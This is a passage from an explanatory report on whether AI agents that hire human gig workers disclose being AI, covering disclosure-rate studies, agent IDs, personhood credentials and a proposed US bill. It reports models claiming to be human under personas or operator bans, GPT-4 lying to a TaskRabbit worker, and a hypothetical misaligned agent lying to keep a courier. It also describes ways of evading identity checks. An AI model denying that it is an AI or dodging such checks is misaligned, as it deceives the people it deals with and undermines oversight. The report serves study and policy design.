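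The usual alternative is a notice, such as a label above a chat window or a recorded sentence at the start of a call. Notices take little effort, and they reach people who never think to ask. But whoever builds the interface has to add them, so a fraudster can leave them out, and an honest firm can forget one somewhere its agent contacts people. Readers also stop noticing them. The notices the team photographed on Claude and on Character.AI, a companion app, were both in small type.

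Watermarks need more cooperation, because the developer has to embed the mark and the platform or reader has to know that a detector exists, run it and understand the result. A watermark may help an investigator afterwards, though it would be of little help with a message as short as Sam's. It is less useful during a conversation, and detecting artificial speech as it streams is still an open problem. A courier who can ask needs no tool and can use his own words. The team wants asking to supplement notices and watermarks, which would remain useful.

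The proposal covers only direct questions, so that people who enjoy role-play can keep the illusion. A model must honestly answer "Are you a human?", including when a user steps out of a story to check. It may answer "Are you my girlfriend?" in character, because an AI can play that role, and it needn't disclose that it is an AI when someone asks how many cats it has. This rule is sensible for a companion app, whose users know they are talking to an AI, but it suits the courier less well. If he asked whether Sam would be at reception, Sam could truthfully answer no and leave him believing that Sam is human, although the EU's rules would require Sam to correct the mistake.

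Gausen and colleagues also considered a fixed code phrase that would make any model identify itself. They rejected it because it would help only people who had learned it, would work badly across languages, and would show anyone retraining a model exactly which input to target.

### The March 2026 study

To see how close existing models came to this standard, the team asked six text models 20 versions of the question. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, Hume's EVI, and one each from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The team also put the questions to GPT-4o and EVI as speech, in six synthetic voices.

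Each question came with one of 35 sets of operator instructions. Five described a helpful assistant, and the other 30 used five characters, each with a name and an age. Every character had a short version and one of about 200 words that covered personality and manner of speaking. Both versions came in three strengths: the character alone, with an order to stay in role, and with an order not to admit to being an AI. The team ran each combination ten times, which gives 7,000 answers per model in text and 42,000 in voice.

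GPT-4o then sorted the answers into clear admissions, claims to be human and evasions. Only clear admissions counted as disclosure. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4o's sorting matched the researchers' own 99 percent of the time.

With the plain assistant instructions, most models almost always disclosed that they were AI, but EVI did so much less often. Adding a character, sometimes only a name and an age, lowered the disclosure rate below 50 percent for most text models, even though these instructions didn't mention hiding anything. Longer descriptions generally lowered the rate further, and so did the order to stay in role. When the instructions forbade disclosure, every text model disclosed less than 1.5 percent of the time.

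The drop caused by a simple character is the more worrying result for honest operators. The importer may have typed "Sam" into a settings page because the form asked for a name, and her system could then stop answering honestly when asked if it is an AI, without her knowing. The last result means that a dishonest operator can hide the AI with one sentence and no technical skill.

The team tried a simple fix on GPT-4o and EVI, adding an instruction to always disclose when asked. When the prohibition was also present, disclosure stayed below 25 percent and was often zero. Without the prohibition, the results were uneven. GPT-4o disclosed more often under every kind of instruction when asked in speech, but in text it did so only as a plain assistant. EVI disclosed more often in text and hardly changed in speech. An honest operator using either model couldn't have relied on the added instruction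 without testing it.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. The study used machine-generated questions, all in English, and each conversation had one question and one answer.

### Newer models and the questions people really ask

*RealityTest*, a June 2026 follow-up from the same institute, fixed several of these weaknesses. It covers 17 text models and six speech models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and uses questions from 784 people in 49 countries. Each person read or heard the last line of an imagined conversation, in one of five languages, and replied with what they would say to find out whether the other party was an AI.

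Only 31 percent of the replies asked directly whether the other party was an AI. Another 18 percent asked about the other party's life, such as whether they were married, and 11 percent asked for something a machine might not be able to do, such as a video call. About 3 percent tried to trick the software, for example by telling it to ignore its instructions and provide a pancake recipe. The remaining 37 percent didn't test the other party. Some of these people had misunderstood the task, but many carried on with the conversation, ended it, or asked about the company behind it.

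Direct questions about whether the other party was a bot were less common in imagined scams and on dating apps than in customer service. The researchers suggest that people don't want to offend a real match by asking. A courier might also worry about offending a client who will rate him.

The researchers tested the models mainly on the direct questions, which should be the easiest to answer honestly. The operator instructions gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and didn't mention disclosure. Disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 percent in text and from 10 to 57 percent in speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13 percent of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86 percent, so a developer can apparently improve a great deal. But a more powerful model isn't always more honest about this. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed 92 percent of the time and its larger Opus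 4.6 only 66 percent. Google's models had some of the lowest rates. Of all the graded answers, 35 percent claimed to be human.

The wording of the question explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did. Even Haiku disclosed less than half the time for some phrasings. Models also disclosed less in roles that involved deceiving someone, such as a scam, than in customer service, although people who are being deceived need an honest answer more.

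The researchers then tested the three best text models and the three best speech models with a one-sentence ban on disclosure, and disclosure rates fell to between 3 and 27 percent. Opus 4.6's rate fell from close to 90 percent with no assigned role to below 5 percent with the ban. Newer models are often more honest by default than GPT-4o was, but they have barely improved at resisting an operator who wants them to hide that they are AI.

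Suppose the courier already suspects that Sam is an AI, and Sam runs on Opus 4.6 with an ordinary role. If he has a 31 percent chance of asking directly and the model has a 66 percent chance of answering honestly, then by a rough calculation he will ask and get an honest answer about one time in five. If the operator has forbidden disclosure, that falls to fewer than two times in a hundred. The true figures would be somewhat higher because indirect questions sometimes produce an admission too.

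### Questions that don't mention AI

How often a model acknowledges being an AI depends heavily on the role it is given. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about their knowledge and expertise, including how they had acquired that knowledge. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being an AI in more than 99 percent of answers. When assigned the role of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner or classical musician, they did so in only 36 percent. Some described medical school and years of surgery instead. In the small business owner role, the one most like Sam's, the models acknowledged being an AI in 34 percent of answers.

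The average for individual models in these roles ranged from about 3 to 74 percent, and a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, explained very little of the difference.

Diep also found that adding a sentence to the neurosurgeon's instructions telling the model to answer honestly about its true nature raised disclosure from 23 to 67 percent, and the model kept its role. With a general instruction to prioritise honesty, disclosure was only 26 percent. The specific sentence substantially increased disclosure in 12 of the 16 models but slightly reduced it in one.

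This result is more encouraging than what the British team got by adding an instruction, though neither remedy worked for every model. An importer who wants Sam to be honest can probably improve its answers with one well-chosen sentence, if she checks the result. The sentence won't help when the operator is hiding that Sam is an AI.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers could bar operators from ordering a model to deny being AI. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives OpenAI's fixed rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of the operator (the company that builds a product on the model) and then those of the user. By default, a model must not mislead anyone, including third parties, which would cover the courier. Only an explicit instruction from the operator or the user cancels this default, so naming an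 agent Sam does not.

OpenAI gives the example of a bot called Fred, whose makers don't want customers to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a customer asks, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot. Fred still admits to being a machine, so the example doesn't settle what should happen if its makers order it to claim to be human. Read literally, the honesty rule would let them, but one of the fixed rules might not, because it requires models to avoid breaking the law. That could help a courier in Rotterdam if the model recognised the legal problem. OpenAI also warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies, but it could act on a violation only if it found out.

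Anthropic's corresponding document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), mostly sets out factors and priorities for the model to weigh, along with some things it should never do. A model's behaviour still depends on how well training instils such a document, and the low rate for Opus 4.6 under a ban shows how far behaviour can fall short of full honesty.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own measurements of how closely its models follow its Model Spec. On 596 test conversations, compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The paper gives no separate figure for admitting to being an AI. The conversations are everyday ones without deliberate tricks, and they leave out agents. Even a perfect score wouldn't reassure the courier, because a model that misled him on an explicit order could still be following the Model Spec.

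### Making the honest answer harder to switch off

Gausen and colleagues suggest several remedies that developers already use for other purposes, such as stopping models from giving dangerous advice. The team didn't test how well these remedies would work for disclosure.

A developer could reward honest answers during training. People or a stronger model would score the model's replies to questions about identity, and training would make high-scoring replies more likely. However, the model might learn to insert "As an AI" where nobody asked. A developer could also write down the principle that the model must disclose when asked, and have the model criticise and revise its own answers to follow that principle, a method called constitutional AI. Anyone can read and amend a written principle, but it may conflict with others, such as following the operator's instructions.

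Adversarial training addresses that conflict most directly. The developer trains the model on instructions that suppress disclosure until operators can change its name, style and claimed expertise but not its honesty about being an AI. This means overriding a paying customer's instructions. OpenAI's document already does so for its fixed rules, so the company could add a ban on claiming to be human without changing how the document works.

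The last remedy is a filter, a separate program that recognises a question about identity and either adds a disclosure or blocks an evasive reply. Developers can update it quickly without retraining the model, but carefully worded messages can fool it. To help the courier, the filter would have to check the messages Sam sends through the gig app as well as those it writes in its owner's chat window.

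### People who don't ask, and models that someone has altered

Disclosure when asked helps only people who think to ask, a limitation Gausen and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a scam in which criminals clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. Someone who hears their daughter crying on the phone is unlikely to ask whether she is an AI. The team argues that built-in disclosure would still inconvenience criminals, who would have to risk being asked or work to suppress the answer. At present, suppressing it takes one sentence, so the deterrent is weak, though adversarial training could strengthen it.

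The team also hopes that public campaigns would teach people to ask. A gig platform could add a button that sends the question for couriers, so they wouldn't have to worry about seeming rude. Developers would also know which wording to test.

Built-in disclosure also assumes that the operator can't alter the model. This is roughly true when a software company pays to use a model that runs on the developer's servers, but false for open-weight models. In the misuse version of the courier's story, the thief could download an open-weight model, remove any filter and retrain it to insist that it is human, or find a copy that someone has already altered. Even with a rented model, she controls the software between Sam and the courier. That software could look for the word "bot" in the courier's messages and send a ready-made denial without passing the question to the model.

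A deceptive model wouldn't need an operator's order to lie. The tests in this section measured how models respond to roles and instructions, but in the misaligned version, Sam has its own reason to lie, because it might lose the courier if it told the truth. GPT-4 was in a similar position when it lied to the TaskRabbit worker, apparently without being told to.

Training for disclosure might still help if the model were only partly misaligned. A model that quietly collects equipment could keep a habit of truthfully saying that it is an AI when asked. But if training failed to give Sam the aims its developer wanted, the developer has less reason to trust that training made Sam honest. A filter would be a better safeguard, for the same reason that a notice added by separate software is safer than an instruction in the prompt.

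## Could AI agents carry identification that people can check?

They could, using the same kind of cryptography that protects online banking. The courier's app could confirm in under a second that Sam is an AI agent and which firm it acts for. But no law clearly requires anyone to issue such a credential or a gig platform to check it. Most of the agent identification in use in late 2026 identifies agents to websites, which don't have to pass that information on to their users. An ID also does little against an operator who leaves it off, unless honest clients identify themselves so routinely that a missing ID looks odd.

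### What the ID would contain

An agent identifier is a label or credential attached to an AI agent that shows it is an AI and may link it to its operator or principal. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) leaves the designer to decide which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or shows only that some agent was involved. The notice "This message comes from an AI agent" shows only that an agent was involved. A bank handling Sam's payment might want an identifier that leads to the importer's account.

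They would also attach an agent card, which could list the underlying system's test results and past incidents, the tools the agent can use, the goals and permissions its user gave it, and the people and companies behind it.

The goals could matter most to the courier, because an ordinary identity notice leaves out the purpose of a task. In the misaligned version, the importer asked only for help with invoices, which doesn't involve fetching a parcel from a storage place. The courier is unlikely to read a card, but the platform's software could compare the stated goal with the errand and hold back jobs that don't match. This would work only if owners described their goals precisely, and many would type something like "help me run my business".

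Two agents built on the same product can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one of them. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a separate ID for each instance, meaning roughly one user's running copy with its own history. Each ID would be a unique code with information attached. They suggest starting with the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

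Those links between agents would help investigators when a crime is split into tasks that each look innocent. If one agent created five others and each hired a worker, an investigator who found one of the five could trace the rest. Chan and colleagues describe a similar case in which several agents make scam calls and the phone company records their IDs. They concede that the police might also trace the callers through internet providers, so the IDs might only save time. A user could also break the link by manually copying the instructions into a new agent.

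Governments could require some services to ask agents for IDs, and services could limit what agents without one may do. Chan and colleagues want any requirement to focus on agents that can have a large effect on the world, including by contacting people. They specifically name crowdwork platforms, since an AI that can persuade people to act for it can do much more than it could alone. But they recommend only limited experiments for now and would still let agents without an ID use services.

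An ID can identify an AI agent without showing who is responsible for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "identity binding" for the missing step, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. Anyone can read a car's number plate, but the public can't normally look up the owner. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the name of the person or company linked to an agent and release it only under set conditions.

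They expect customers to welcome such checks, just as customers welcome identity checks on Uber and DoorDash drivers. The courier probably had to prove his identity to get work, while Sam needed only a first name.

### One check, step by step

These proposals could be combined into a check, based on digital signatures, that the courier would hardly notice. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key to compute a code from a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the code came from the secret key's holder and that nobody has changed the message since.

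1. **Enrolment.** The importer proves her identity and her firm's registration to an issuer, such as a bank, a public register or a specialist company.
2. **The credential.** The software company creates a pair of keys for her agent and sends the public one to the issuer. The issuer signs a short statement that the key's holder is an AI agent, that it acts for this firm, and that the statement expires on a certain date.
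3. **The message.** Sam writes to the courier. Separate software, which the model can't alter, signs the text together with the job number, the courier's account and the time, and attaches the credential.
4. **The check.** The courier's app verifies both signatures and looks for the issuer on a list the platform accepts. It also confirms that the credential is current, that the issuer hasn't cancelled it, and that the job number is the right one.
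5. **What the courier sees.** Above the message, the app shows "AI agent, acting for a registered tile importer", with a button for reaching a human at the firm.

This would stop the three attacks that *IDs for AI Systems* describes. Altering the credential on its way to the courier would break the signature. Forging one would require the issuer's key. Someone who copied a real credential onto another agent would lack the secret key that signs the messages, and any old signed message they reused would carry the wrong job number.

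The check can't show whether the issuer did its work properly. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites, apparently because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from certification. Agent credentials could attract the same kind of customer. In the misuse version, the tile firm is a front, but it would pass enrolment if it is properly registered. The courier would then see a reassuring label on an errand that moves stolen phones, though the police would at least have a lead.

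In the misaligned version, every signature would be valid, because Sam does run on the firm's account. The button would help if the courier pressed it. A better safeguard would be for the signing software to send the importer a copy of each message to someone new. Any signed message to a new contact would then alert her, and Sam could avoid that only by writing from an account without an ID.

### Asking humans to prove that they are human

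The alternative is for people to carry proof that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. A state might offer one to everybody with a tax number. Each issuer gives a person at most one, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym on every website, so neither the websites nor the issuer can track a person from one site to another. The holder uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything further.

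The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to turn up in person with documents or break strong cryptography. It can help the courier without Sam's cooperation, because a thief who leaves an "AI agent" label off her agent still can't easily fake a proof of personhood. Personhood credentials should therefore work better than agent IDs when the operator is hostile or has built the agent herself, if most human clients are willing to get them.

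Personhood credentials work badly when a person proves she is human and then hands the account to an agent. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could do this on a dating site and that the site would struggle to notice. The tile importer would do it innocently, by verifying the gig account when she opened it and connecting Sam a minute later. From then on, the courier would see a "verified human" badge on an AI's messages, which would be worse than seeing no badge.

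The platform could instead ask for new proof with every job, perhaps a fingerprint on the client's phone. In the case of the misaligned agent, the platform would ask the importer to approve a delivery she had never heard of, which is about the best warning she could get. But a busy owner might approve the request without reading it, and a thief would approve it knowingly.

An agent could also pay someone to pass the check. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to bots, if a service doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential. Bots already send CAPTCHAs to human solvers for a fraction of a cent each. GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to do something similar, so an agent might use one unwitting helper's credential to appear human when it hires the next. Limiting each person to one credential per issuer restrains this, because each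 lender has few to lend and a platform can suspend them.

People can also use personhood credentials to vouch for AI agents. Adler and colleagues imagine an anonymous marketplace where a person attaches their credential to their AI assistant, so that other users know a real person is behind it. If the assistant causes harm, its owner may lose the right to verify agents there. The marketplace could also detect that several agents belong to the same person without learning who that person is. With such a credential, the courier would know that a person is behind Sam, but he wouldn't know whom to call or sue. Adler and colleagues agree that some situations require identifying whoever an agent acts for.

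### What exists now

Browsers and bots have long sent websites a line of text, called the user-agent string, that names the software. The sender can type anything there, so the string doesn't prove what the software is. Since 2025, engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, have been working on a replacement called Web Bot Auth. A bot signs each request to a website, and the site checks the signature against a published key.

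Payment companies have similar schemes. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell approved shopping agents from other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from earlier that year, gives an agent a payment token tied to the cardholder's permission. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations should identify the agents in their systems and control what those agents may do. The World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, already has a format for verifiable credentials that would suit the statement about Sam in the worked example.

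Most of this work identifies agents to websites, shops and employers. The European Commission comes closest to helping the courier, because its Guidelines include a request that an agent name its principal to the person it contacts. The Commission also suggests digital identity wallets, apps that hold official credentials, for proving identity. EU countries are due to offer these wallets to residents around the end of 2026. But the suggestion isn't binding, and the courier's app would still need a way to read the proof.

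A gig platform could check an AI agent's signature when the agent connects and show the courier a label. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes agent channels, separate entrances for agents that would make this labelling automatic. Agents can now use websites made for humans, so a channel has to offer them an advantage over the ordinary site, such as letting them post more jobs.

RentAHuman has an entrance for software, but its records still labelled the clients who used that entrance as human, so an entrance alone isn't enough to identify AI agents.

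### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Congress is considering a bill that would make some bots identify themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), H.R. 9915, defines a bot as software that accesses a website or other internet source, and it lists AI agents among the examples. A stealth bot is one that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose beforehand. The bill would ban two things:

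- using a stealth bot in a way that would probably harm or overload an online service, either technically or as a business
- intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI

One delivery job would hardly burden a gig platform, so Sam probably wouldn't fall under the ban on harmful access. The ban on disguise doesn't require that kind of harm (Brown, 2026, *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*), so it is more promising for the courier. An importer who named her agent Sam so that it would pass for a human client might well violate this ban. The bill doesn't specify who has to be misled, so a lawyer could argue that deceiving the courier counts.

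But the bill was written with websites in mind. A bot would have to make its disclosure in a form the website's operator can access, and the "purpose" it discloses includes what it will do with the pages' content, such as training an AI. The Office of Rep. Foushee (2026), one of the sponsors, described the problem as operators not knowing who is accessing their systems. Even if Sam complied, only the platform would be sure to find out.

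The word "intentionally" also brings back the main weakness of California's law, since Sam could pass for a human without the importer intending it.

The penalties are much larger than California's. The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could sue for compensation on behalf of their residents. The bill gives the courier no right to sue.

Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. As of late September, Brown had found no further action. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version on 18 November with the support of 131 organisations, according to News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that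 hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

New York is further along with a narrower bill. Its legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act in June 2026, and the bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in mid-October (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg 2026, *Web Scraping Digest*). It covers bots that visit news websites, so it wouldn't affect a gig platform.

EFF opposes the federal bill. Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, accept that some bots overload websites but argue that the bill misses the bad ones and hurts everyone else, since people rely on bots to search and archive the web. Brown gives the example of a researcher testing whether a shop charges different people different prices. If the researcher's software identifies itself, the shop can change what it shows. This is a strong objection to requiring bots in general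 to identify themselves, but it has little force against requiring it only of agents that offer strangers work.

### When the ID is missing

A missing ID proves nothing while most clients don't carry one. In the invented example from earlier, 50 of 1,000 clients are agents. If half of those agents started to identify themselves, the other 25 would be among 975 unlabelled clients, and the chance that an unlabelled client is an agent would fall from 5 percent to under 3 percent. The courier would then have slightly more reason to assume that an unlabelled Sam is human, which would help a thief who uses an unlabelled agent.

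A missing ID is more informative if human clients also carry proof. If 90 percent of the 950 humans have a personhood credential, the unlabelled group shrinks to 95 humans and 25 agents, so about one in five is an agent. If 99 percent of the humans have one, nearly three in four unlabelled clients are agents. A missing ID is therefore a strong warning only when almost every honest client has some kind of proof.

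Adler and colleagues think AI agents could come to carry identification voluntarily. They cite an economic model in which people who can prove good news have a reason to reveal it, so others start to treat silence as bad news. An agent with a trustworthy principal would therefore identify itself, and the agents that didn't would stand out. This assumes that disclosure takes little money or effort, that couriers understand what a missing label means, and that a label does the client no harm. If couriers turned down jobs from AI clients, even an honest operator would have a reason not to disclose.

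Agents that people run on their own computers pose another difficulty. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates behind the padlock in a browser. Small operators would then not have to use a large company's agent. But Let's Encrypt confirms only that an applicant controls a web address, and a similar service for agents would give IDs to thieves as readily as to anyone else. If the service also verified applicants' identities, thieves might not enrol.

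*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that companies that rent out computing power could notice large numbers of agents running on their machines. But a single agent booking a courier uses far too little computing power to attract attention.

IDs can also be stolen or lent. A fraudster might steal the importer's secret key, or pay a legitimate firm to let her agent use its credential. A firm that lends its ID risks its reputation, which should deter established businesses more than new ones. Short expiry dates limit the damage from theft, as does quick cancellation if the owner notices.

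All of this depends on whether platforms want IDs. They have some good reasons to, because fake accounts cost them money. Chan, Wei and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to stream music he had created with AI. A gig platform also wants workers to trust its clients.

Every check at sign-up loses some customers, and a platform that earns a fee on each job may prefer not to learn that a good client is a machine. If only one platform requires checks, its agents may move to a competitor. Like other standards, IDs are of little use until others recognise them.

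Web browsers solved a similar problem by warning users about sites that lacked a secure connection, which pushed almost every site to adopt one. The largest gig platforms could have the same influence if they acted together. They could limit how many jobs an unidentified client may post, without banning anyone. That would have slowed the RentAHuman account that posted job after job within seconds.

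### Privacy and the power of issuers

An ID that helps an investigator can also help someone track an innocent person. An agent's activities reveal what its owner buys, whom she writes to and when. Chan and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that governments may find it easier to monitor agents than people, because much of the agents' activity passes through the few companies that run them.

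If an agent's ID code stays the same across websites, they could use it to track its user, as they do with cookies. Thieves could also steal the ID records, or use the IDs to pick out valuable agents to hijack.

Some clients have urgent reasons for privacy. Someone who has left a violent partner may use an agent to have her belongings collected, and wouldn't want the courier, or anyone who questions him, to learn her name. Identity binding can allow for this. The courier would see only that Sam is an AI acting for a verified person, while an intermediary would keep her name and release it under a court order.

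The conditions for releasing an identity matter as much as the cryptography. New York's crawler bill would let news publishers subpoena internet companies for an alleged violator's identity without first filing a lawsuit. Martinez and colleagues found no apparent limit on what publishers could do with that information.

Protecting privacy also makes it harder to catch crimes that are split into errands. Adler and colleagues want pseudonyms that nobody can link across websites, even if the websites and the issuer cooperate. If Krook's imagined terrorist used five platforms to hire five workers, such pseudonyms would hide the connection between the jobs. The family links in *IDs for AI Systems* would reveal it, but they would also reveal a lot of lawful activity. A compromise is to let an intermediary link the pseudonyms when a court orders it, but the intermediary would then hold information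 that nobody else is supposed to have.

Identification would concentrate power in issuers, who would decide who can get a credential, and in large platforms, which would decide which issuers to accept. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on government papers would shut many of them out at first. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents.

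Adler and colleagues recommend several competing issuers, independent audits and published software. Having several issuers would let people avoid one they distrust, though each person could then get a few credentials instead of one. Competition also doesn't guarantee careful checks, since some customers will look for the issuer that asks the fewest questions.

A trusted ID could also incriminate the wrong person. In the misaligned version, the credential ties the importer's firm to a parcel she knew nothing about. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, partly because innocent users may lack the means to show that the system failed.

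These drawbacks grow with the number of activities that require an ID. Requiring one for every bot that reads a web page would expose journalists, researchers and ordinary readers, while requiring one only for agents that offer strangers paid work would affect far fewer people. Platforms for such work usually have the client's payment details already, so the ID would mainly add that the client is an AI, which the courier doesn't know.

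## Do people act differently when they know an AI is giving the instructions?

Knowing that Sam is an AI protects the courier only if it changes what he does, for example if he declines the job, asks what it is for or tells somebody about it. The experiments so far suggest that it probably wouldn't. People who know they are dealing with an AI often buy less from it, cooperate with it less and feel less guilty about taking advantage of it. But when an AI sets an ordinary rule or offers advice, people seem to follow it about as often as they would if it came from a human. They may be more willing to refuse an AI than a human when the request is openly wrong, but the courier's errand looks harmless.

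No published experiment appears to have had an AI hand out paid errands and tell only some of the workers that it was an AI. The existing evidence comes from sales calls, games and short online tasks, and nearly all of it measures whether people go along with a request, not whether they ask questions about it or report it.

### Buying and cooperating

The largest effect comes from sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, the publisher's summary) to receive a tightly scripted call from a chatbot or a human. When the bot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as proficient sales staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it identified itself before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7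 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, had shorter calls, and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

This is good evidence that one sentence can change what people do, because real customers were deciding whether to spend their own money. But they lost nothing by turning down a sales call, whereas the courier is looking for work and would lose $45. The drop was also smaller when the bot identified itself later, which matters here because a gig app that shows the notice only after the courier accepts would be disclosing late. It was smaller too among customers with experience of AI. Far more people have that experience now than in 2019, so the same calls would probably produce a smaller drop today.

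In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 online workers played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Some played against a person and some against a learning program, and the researchers misled about half of them about which it was. The program was slightly better than people at getting its partner to cooperate, as long as the partner believed it was human. When players knew it was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points and the advantage disappeared. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference.

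In the first round, however, players who thought they faced a bot cooperated about as often as the others, and a clear gap appeared only from the second round. A courier who does a single errand for Sam is in a situation closer to the first round than to the fiftieth. The game also measures something like generosity to a partner, while the courier is working for a fee.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies that compared how people treat human partners and artificial ones of equal ability. People were noticeably less generous to the artificial partners, and somewhat less inclined to behave morally towards them or feel guilty. But when the outcome was uncertain, they were as willing to rely on an artificial partner as on a human one, and they were as willing to deal with it again. Those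 two measures are closer to the courier's choice than generosity is. The analysis covered 23 kinds of response, but not obedience to an instruction. The studies date from 2003 to 2024, so few could have used anything like Sam.

### Being persuaded

Sam also has to persuade the courier to take the job, mostly by offering a fee. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI label makes an argument less persuasive. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a short case, written by GPT-4o, for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author.

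Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Among participants who saw the AI label, it rose about a tenth of a point more than among those who saw no label and about one point less than among those who saw the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. Doubt about the label doesn't explain this result, since 94.6 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it. Older participants were somewhat less persuaded when the label named an AI instead of a human.

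The team planned the experiment to detect a difference of about three points, so it could have missed a smaller one. The word "expert" may also have made the AI more convincing than a plain notice would have. Among the people who saw no label, 31 percent guessed that an AI had written the text, so that group was less sure of a human author than the courier is.

Other researchers have found a larger penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which readers judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Asking people how persuasive a text is encourages them to rate an AI's writing lower, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds. In another experiment in the survey, people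 thought an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, but they were just as willing to use its advice or pass it on. A courier who reacted this way would still deliver the parcel despite thinking less of Sam.

### Following ordinary instructions

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) may be the closest recent test of whether people obey an AI. Each of its 977 American participants saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen, which vanished one per second. Pressing a stop button saved whatever was left, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus before pressing it. Waiting took 12 seconds and so cost $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

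One group knew that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other knew that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it. The two groups obeyed at almost the same rate, 64.3 percent for ChatGPT and 63.9 percent for the human, although the researchers had expected people to obey the human more often. Participants also felt much closer to another user than to ChatGPT, at 5.7 against 3.9 on an 11-point scale. With just under 500 people in each group, the study could have missed a real gap of up to about six percentage points, but not an effect as large as the one on sales.

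As in the courier's case, the instruction was harmless and came without a reason, but obeying it cost the participants money, whereas Sam pays the courier. If nearly two-thirds of people will follow a pointless rule from ChatGPT at their own expense, even more should agree to a sensible errand for a fee. However, ChatGPT never wrote to the participants. The researchers put its rule on the screen, and some people may have obeyed because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

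Paid workers also seem to accept lower pay from an AI manager, at least for a while. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe three times, with ten minutes per attempt. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed human-written principles paid 18 cents, about 40 percent less, but its workers stayed as motivated as those with human managers and found their treatment as fair.

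Dong and colleagues think people take a poor rating from a machine less personally. When a human gave the ratings with advice from the same AI, workers again resented a rating below their own estimate. Workers did react badly to a second AI that cut pay by 60 percent, and both their motivation and their sense of fairness fell. They were mostly young men playing a game, and the AI rated their work but didn't assign it. Still, a courier who knows that Sam is an AI may well accept a lower fee or a ruder message than he would from a human client.

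### Requests to do something wrong

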